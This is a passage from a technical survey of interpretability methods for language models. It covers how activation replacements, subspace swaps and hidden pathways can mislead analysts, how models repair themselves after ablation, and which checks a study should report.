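The kind of replacement affects how far a patched run departs from a normal one.

| Replacement | The component's new value | Its combination with the rest of the run |
|---|---|---|
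| Zeros | Possibly one that no input produces | Usually new |
| Dataset average | Often lies between values that occur | Usually new |
| Whole activation from another prompt | Natural | Possibly new |
| Subspace from another prompt | A mixture that may be new | Possibly new |

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured a side effect of different ways of replacing a head's output. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and scales up what is left. They tested a head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it added most to the correct token's logit. The divisor fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on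 all of them when they used zeros. For another head in the last layer, using zeros sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been helping.

Whole activations from other prompts look safest by this measure, but each also carries content from its source prompt. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers, they used activations from 15 different source prompts for each base prompt. On average this cancelled the layer's direct contribution to the answer, but the result varied a lot between source prompts, so a single replacement gives a poor estimate.

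### An illusion in two dimensions

A subspace swap can create an effect that neither prompt's activation would have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping a direction changes the output only if the direction's value differs between the prompts and later layers respond to it. A single direction can meet both conditions by combining a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with an unrelated dormant direction, which can affect the output but normally stays constant.

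Suppose a layer has an activation (c, d). c is 1 if a certain name comes first in the sentence and −1 if it comes second, but no part of the network uses c. d is always 0, and the layer adds 3d to the final score. The rest of the network adds 2 to the score if the name comes first and subtracts 2 if it comes second. A positive score means that the model answers as if the name came first.

Now swap along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The source's activation is (1, 0), so its coordinate along v is 1/√2, and the base's is −1/√2. The difference is √2, and the patched activation is

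(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

| Run | (c, d) | Layer adds | Rest adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: name first | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Base: name second | (−1, 0) | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Base with c swapped | (1, 0) | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Base with d swapped | (−1, 0) | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Base with both swapped | (1, 0) | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Base with the diagonal swapped | (0, 1) | 3 | −2 | 1 |

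Only the diagonal swap changes the answer. The opposite swap gives (0, −1) and a score of −1, so the diagonal passes an interchange test in both directions. An analyst who saw only these results would conclude that the model uses information from this layer about which name came first, although the layer contributes nothing in any normal run.

If v makes an angle α with the c axis, the swap changes d by 2 cos α sin α. This is largest at 45°, where it equals 1. A search that rewards large effects will therefore favour an even mixture of the two directions.

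The same numbers can also be described along the two diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both vary with the name's position, and their effects on the score are equal and opposite. In this description, the layer does hold two copies of the information, and the swap stops their effects from cancelling.

### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues expected to find such directions inside MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons, and a matrix turns their activations into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore have no effect on later computation, though they can vary with the input.

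They tested this on IOI, using pairs of prompts that differ in the order of the two names. DAS learned one direction for this order in the MLP's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream, both at the last token in layer 8. The test prompts had new names, objects, places and templates. In the table, a drop of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name.

| What they swapped | Average drop in logit difference | Answers switched |
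|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all hidden neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Stream: same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed, and swapping all the hidden neurons slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part that the three name mover heads don't read. The learned direction was also close to the one that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names. Their cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for unrelated directions.

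They then replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, trained a direction on the random layer's activations and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction had. Evidently, the effect only requires the layer to sit between the heads that write the signal and those that read it. The layer doesn't need to have learned anything about names, much as flexible alignment maps could fit an algorithm to an untrained network.

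Makelov and colleagues also connect the illusion to fact editing. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a similar intervention on one direction closely imitated ROME's edits, but it had almost no effect once they removed its disconnected part. An edit may thus work by activating a dormant route in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that tracing poorly predicts where edits succeed.

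### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions are common in MLP layers but reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect the geometry of distributed representations and that a good method should find them. Inputs move a layer's activations along some surface, and nothing forces that surface to be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful representation can also have a disconnected part.

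Wu and colleagues support this with a toy network from the original paper. It copies an input x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues call h₃ the genuine direction and the sum of h₁ and h₂ an illusory one. Wu and colleagues split the h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When x is 1 in the base input and 5 in the source input, swapping h₃ gives an output of 5, but swapping along the remainder gives only 1.8. The test would therefore reject the direction that both groups consider genuine.

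This calculation leaves the remainder shorter than length 1, although the formula for swapping along a direction requires a unit vector. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their case, but it makes the output 5, so the genuine direction passes the test. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the labels are artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the directions' roles.

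Wu and colleagues object that a 4.2% rate of switched answers means the experiments failed to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing an answer, as when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But in that example, the model barely prefers one answer to begin with. GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so a 46.7% drop is roughly 1.6, which is a lot for one component when several heads share the signal.

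Their criticism of a separate experiment on factual recall is more damaging. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The result can support only the algorithm "return the source's answer", and the direction may not work for any other fact.

Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search and got nearly the same numbers, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. IIA rose from 11% in the stream entering the layer to 48% in the output of its attention heads, so the position signal seems to come mainly from attention. Neither side thinks the MLP carries this signal in a normal run, and both think DAS can find a faithful direction in the residual stream.

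Researchers still disagree about how to describe a direction whose effect normally cancels out or never appears. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation, and that the MLP could in principle contain two meaningful signals that cancel. They consider this unlikely because, by their argument, such a direction should exist in every MLP layer between two communicating components, while circuits usually exclude most MLP layers. The result with random weights is strong evidence against cancellation in this layer, though it doesn't rule it out everywhere.

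A researcher can correctly conclude from this result that swapping the MLP direction changes the answer. But the result is misleading if taken as evidence that the model uses this direction to track the order of the names, which is the claim researchers usually want to make.

### Harmless and harmful departures

A dormant direction by definition doesn't vary across inputs, so any swap that changes activations along it takes the network outside its natural range. Grant and colleagues later widened the dispute beyond dormant directions by comparing patched and natural activations for three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, passing activations through a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three methods, the patched activations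 were further from natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. These distances compare whole groups, so they don't show how often a single intervention leaves the natural range.

Some unnatural activations are harmless. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a value that is normally 3 in long sentences and 1 in short ones. Copying the 1 into a long sentence creates a combination that doesn't normally occur, but it can't change the output because both values are positive.

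Other departures activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. In one of their examples, a network computes

n₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

n₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

n₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and assigns an input to class A if the sum is positive. Class A produces the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B produces (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). No natural input activates n₃. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Now n₁ and n₂ are 0 and n₃ is 0.5, so the network outputs A, as the analyst hoped, but through a neuron that no natural A input uses.

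Averaging can also fail in this example. The mean of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which all three neurons are 0, so the network doesn't assign it to A.

A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a class C and a context signal. When the signal is 0.8, the patched run above switches to C, although no natural run produces C at that signal. Nobody can test every context, so a swap that looks harmless on one set of prompts may not be harmless on another.

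One remedy adds a penalty to DAS. For each swap, the method averages natural activations from inputs that already have the variable values the swap should produce. The penalty grows with the distance between the patched activation and this average. On the price task in Alpaca, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

Another version of the penalty applies only to the directions that hold the variables. In a test on artificial data with ten classes, the earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. Alignments trained with the penalty also worked better on a group of classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73% of the variation in IIA on those classes.

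The penalty reduces all departures from natural activations, whether or not they matter, and Grant and colleagues stress that even a small departure can activate a hidden pathway. The penalty also requires natural inputs with the right combination of values. The price dataset had few such inputs, so Grant and colleagues had to generate more.

### Self-repair

Even a perfectly natural replacement can give a misleading result if later components respond to the change. Using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues compared what each layer adds directly to the answer's logit with how far the logit falls when they replace the layer's output. The fall was smaller than the direct contribution for most prompts and layers, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the replacement may also disrupt later layers.

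Two responses account for this. A later attention layer often contributed more after an earlier one was removed, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for backup heads, as Wang and colleagues suspected it was for those in GPT-2.

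Rushing and Nanda found the same thing for single heads across ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count 0.3 as self-repair. The amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

By one estimate, perhaps 30% of self-repair comes from the final rescaling alone. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

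Some compensation is part of normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one wrote. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, and the next layer adjusted its correction to the size of the contribution. If a layer is removed from such a model, the next layer has nothing to correct, and the missing correction would look like repair. The paper did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

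A small effect after an ablation can mean that the component does little, that another component compensated for its loss, or that later layers would have erased its output anyway.

### Checks to report

No single check rules out all of these problems, but a study can report several at little cost:

- The distance between patched and natural activations, next to the distance between two natural samples. Grant and colleagues also suggest isolating the part of a patched activation that nearby natural ones can't account for, and adding it to many other activations to see whether it changes the output.
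- For a direction inside an MLP layer, the effect without its disconnected part, the effect of swapping the whole layer, and the result with random weights. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream where possible.
- Results for more than one kind of replacement, with many source prompts for each.
- A component's direct contribution alongside the effect of removing it, and both noising and denoising.
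- The inputs on which swaps fail, which Li and colleagues recommend examining instead of relying on one overall IIA, and results on prompts from contexts that the search did not use.
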